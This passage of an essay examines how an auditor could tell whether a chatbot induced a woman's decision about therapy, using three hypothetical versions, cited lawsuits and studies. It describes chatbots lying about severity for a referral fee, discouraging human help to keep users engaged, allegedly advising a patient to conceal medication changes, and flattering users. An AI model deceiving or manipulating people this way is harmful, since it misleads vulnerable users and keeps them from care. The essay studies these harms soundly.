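The psychologist also asks the company to preserve the model, because he may want to give it Dana's messages again with the promotion switched off. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Wan used, from its consumer app in February 2026. Once a company has withdrawn a model, an outsider can't repeat the conversation without the company's help.

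In version 1, his most useful evidence is a text Dana sent her sister the week before she first opened the chatbot, saying she might finally ring someone about her sleep. In version 2, he obtains the referral contract. In version 3, he has Dana's first-week request for an affordable therapist with evening appointments and everything that followed it, but the company won't release its training records. In any of the three versions, he would have to reconsider his conclusion if Dana had a second chatbot account she forgot to mention.

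### What the chatbot did, and whether it mattered

The psychologist checks each factual claim in version 1 and finds them all accurate. The company earned nothing from the appointment. He classifies the influence as rational persuasion, and he can be confident because anyone could repeat the check. He would reconsider the classification if there were evidence of a hidden payment.

In version 2, the chatbot told Dana that she was severely depressed. A doctor finds persistent insomnia and only mild depression, which is still enough to make therapy worth trying. Dana might have been much worse on the night she booked, so the psychologist checks what she had typed by then and finds nothing to support the word "severe". Together with the contract, this is strong evidence of deception.

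For version 3, he gives the messages to two raters who don't know what Dana decided. They agree that the remarks about waiting lists were true, that the chatbot never mentioned any therapist with an available appointment, and that it sounded hurt when Dana planned to ring her sister. They disagree about whether to call this manipulation.

The pattern could have arisen without anyone planning it. Many of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped mentioning human help and offered their own instead, and OpenAI said after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The psychologist notes that the advice was one-sided and that he doesn't know why, though he might find the reason in the training records.

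He doesn't need to estimate the difference in version 1. If accurate information persuaded Dana to go, that is no objection to her decision.

In version 2, it turns out that the company had tested the promotion by giving a random half of its users an honest chatbot. These are the (invented) results for users with complaints like Dana's:

| Outcome | Promotional chatbot | Honest chatbot | Least probability that the promotion made the difference for someone who booked |
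|---|---|---|---|
| Booked any therapist | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| Booked at the paying clinic | 12% | 2% | 83% |

The last column is the lower bound on the probability of necessity. The promotion very probably determined where Dana went. It is unclear whether it determined that she went at all, because the true probability in the first row could be anything from 17% to 100%. The 83% would not apply to her if, for example, she had saved the clinic's address before the chatbot mentioned it.

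The company did not run such a test in version 3, and the people in the published experiments were too different from Dana to base an estimate on their results, so the psychologist leaves the estimate blank.

### What Dana says, before and after

In version 1, Dana tells the interviewer that she rang a doctor's surgery in March and hung up when someone answered. Her phone records confirm the call. In version 2, she says she booked because she had learned that she was severely depressed, and chose the clinic because it was ten minutes away and open in the evening. She thinks she would have seen someone eventually. The psychologist gives that prediction little weight, but her reason for booking is useful because it shows that she still believes the lie.

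In version 3 she says that she doesn't want to be a burden. People often say this without a chatbot prompting them, even though it sounds like something the chatbot would say. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used conversational AI during a mental health crisis, 26% of survey respondents said they hadn't wanted to burden another person. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) described the same fear, along with shame, and some used a chatbot for company although they would have preferred a person.

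The psychologist therefore checks who raised the subject first. On the second evening Dana wrote that she was sick of bothering her sister, and the chatbot first mentioned tired friends four days later. So the worry began with her, though the chatbot may have made it worse. Once he has made sure that she isn't in danger and that her sister will keep in touch, Dana agrees to spend two weeks without the chatbot. She rings her sister often in the first week and hardly at all in the second, which is weak evidence either way.

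He then tells her what he found. In version 2, he tells her about the lie and gives her the doctor's assessment in the same conversation, because otherwise she might conclude that nothing is wrong with her. In version 3, he shows her the one-sided advice and tells her that he couldn't determine whether it changed her mind.

Three weeks later he asks again. Waiting alone wouldn't have been enough in version 2. Anthropic's user ratings suggested that someone who still believes a lie has no reason to change her answer, so the disclosure has to come first.

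Dana's answers differ across the three versions. In version 1, she has been to two sessions, isn't sure she likes the therapist, and wants to continue. In version 2, she wants therapy but not from that clinic. In version 3, the psychologist has found her an affordable appointment on a Tuesday evening. She cancels it, goes to a second one, says it was all right, and hasn't decided whether to go back.

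### Three verdicts

In version 1, the decision was probably her own. She was considering getting help before the chatbot said anything, its information was accurate, and she stood by the decision later. Her doubts about the therapist don't count against this, because people can dislike the results of decisions they made themselves.

**In Version 2, the decision was tainted by deception, though the need is real.** The chatbot lied to her, and she had good reason to seek help. More evidence of one wouldn't cancel the other, so this verdict isn't halfway between "hers" and "not hers". The chatbot probably induced her choice of clinic. Her present decision to have therapy elsewhere is a new one, made with accurate information.

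**Version 3 is undetermined.** The evidence would look much the same whether the chatbot had turned Dana against therapists or only agreed with a reluctance she already had. Training records that showed a reward for keeping users talking would support the first explanation, though they wouldn't prove that the training had worked on her. If she attended therapy regularly for several months, now that she has a real offer, that would also suggest she had never preferred the chatbot as such.

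### Two ways to be wrong

The psychologist could have doubted a sound decision. If he had told the Dana of version 1 that the chatbot had probably talked her into it, she might have cancelled. No one seems to have measured how many people an audit would put off, but intentions to seek help are fragile. Nepal and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that most people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide don't call it. Efforts to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes without, on average, changing what they do. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, so delay could be worst for those who need it most.

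Doubt can also discredit the person. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. An auditor commits it if he assumes that a depressed woman who confides in a chatbot must be easily led, and so discounts her account of her sleep. A doctor might do the same on hearing that a patient's worry "came from ChatGPT".

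The opposite mistake is to miss an induced decision. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges both kinds of harm. According to the complaint, Scott Winters, a pastor in his fifties, saw a series of doctors from 2022, and they largely dismissed his symptoms. He searched for answers himself, got two diagnoses in 2024, and later came to rely on ChatGPT for health advice. He alleges that it told him to rest in a recliner and not to consider his dizzy spells serious until he had at least eight more, while his family urged him to get medical care. In July 2025 blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and he says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them. If his account is right, his doctors' disbelief was part of the reason he turned to ChatGPT, and its advice then kept him from getting the medical care he needed.

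The allegation closest to version 3 concerns Joseph Ceccanti, who had religious delusions. In April 2025 he asked ChatGPT about seeing a therapist. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special* describes the complaint as alleging that the chatbot gave him no information to help him find one and presented continuing to talk with it as the better option. He died by suicide four months later. In the Wan case, the family alleges that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctors that she was reducing her medication.

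None of these allegations has been proved. OpenAI has called the Wan and Ceccanti cases heartbreaking. It says that Wan used an older model, that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of the court records, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Eight US states had sued OpenAI earlier that month, partly over allegedly harmful medical advice (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* points out that a harmful outcome doesn't by itself prove negligence. It also doesn't show that the chatbot changed the person's decision. Lawyers choose the worst messages for a complaint, so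 these cases show what might happen to someone but give little evidence of how often it does.

How sure an auditor needs to be depends on what he proposes to do. Let *p* be the probability that the decision was induced, *C* the harm his response would do if the decision was sound, and *H* the harm it would prevent if the decision was induced. The response does more good than harm on average when

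p > C / (C + H)

Offering Dana a free appointment with an independent therapist burdens her little. If *C* is 1 and *H* is 20, the offer is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 5%. Cancelling her therapy could do far more harm, and it prevents little if she needs therapy anyway. If *C* is 20 and *H* is 5, cancelling is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 80%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an undetermined verdict can justify an offer in version 3 but not taking anything away from her.

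### What a finding of influence should change

An auditor who finds objectionable influence should usually add independent advice or help the person change provider. The auditor should seldom recommend refusing the person help, because how someone came to ask for help doesn't determine whether they need it. In version 2, Dana can keep her appointment at the paying clinic until another therapist has a place for her, unless the clinic is unsafe or is overcharging her.

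The company that owns the chatbot can be fined, or made to pay Dana back, even if the clinic treats her for a few weeks. Withholding her treatment because the company would otherwise keep its fee would punish the wrong person.

A better objection is that some help is dangerous. If a chatbot persuades someone to have an operation they don't need, the surgeon should refuse, just as he should if they had thought of it alone. The plan described in the Wan complaint cut her dose to zero over about 25 days without any doctor's approval. A doctor who learned of it should have tried to stop it, whoever thought of it first. Influence matters most when a treatment is reasonable for some people but hard to reverse, because the case for going ahead then depends heavily on what the patient wants. In those cases, a delay for independent advice is justified.

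Version 3 raises a different difficulty because the provider to change is the chatbot, which may be the only one Dana talks to at night. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* wished that people didn't have to rely on a bot as their main way of talking about their feelings, but taking the bot away wouldn't have given that person anyone else to talk to. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* proposes using AI as a bridge to human help, and some of its participants had used a chatbot to practise difficult conversations. Dana could rehearse the call to her sister with her chatbot, or with a different one if hers keeps discouraging her.

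Whoever offers Dana human help should also ask what is stopping her from getting it. If the cost is stopping her, hearing a fifth time that therapy works won't help. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2% of the 8,818 replies in which chatbots urged simulated users to seek outside help asked about barriers to getting it.

### The auditor's own influence

By the end of version 3, the psychologist has interviewed Dana, interrupted her evenings, criticised her chatbot and found her a therapist. If she now chooses therapy, someone could fairly ask whether he induced that decision.

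An AI auditor might make this worse. Business Standard reports a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did. If Dana asks a chatbot whether the booking was really her idea, it may agree with whatever she already suspects and leave her surer than the evidence warrants. The chatbot under investigation would be the worst one to ask, because its maker has an interest in the answer.

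The chatbot study by Nepal and colleagues shows how researchers can limit an examiner's influence. Every simulated user refused help in the same scripted words. During the conversations, a model from a company whose products weren't under test judged whether each reply still recommended outside help. A second model coded all the replies afterwards. A team member coded 100 of them without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 90.9% of judgments. But the second model came from xAI, which also made one of the chatbots under test, and with only one human rater, the team couldn't measure how often two people would agree.

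An audit of a real person can borrow most of this.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate AI system | The company's interest in clearing its own product | A tendency to agree with Dana, and any errors both systems share |
| A human reviewer | Errors common to AI systems | The reviewer's own opinion of therapy and of chatbots |
| Fixed questions | Leading questions made up on the spot | Whatever the list omits, and the ideas it suggests to her |
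| A published method | Changing the standard after seeing the evidence | Companies can train their chatbots to pass |

These work best together, and the human reviewer is probably the hardest to do without. A script can't detect that Dana has started to cry, or that she says yes to everything because she wants the interview to end. But the reviewer should see the record before the AI's conclusion, because someone who already knows the conclusion will tend to find reasons for it.

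The psychologist should also keep a record of his own conversations with her. Someone could then audit him, and someone else could audit that auditor. In practice, further audits have little point once another examiner, starting from the same record, would probably give Dana the same recommendation.

Version 2 reaches that point quickly, because the contract and the false message would be the same no matter who read them. Version 3 may never reach it, because so much depends on what Dana tells him, and he found her the appointment and plainly hopes she will keep it. He can reduce the pressure on her by having someone else ask the final questions and by making clear that she may say no, but he can't remove it. He should therefore state in his findings that he influenced her too, and how.
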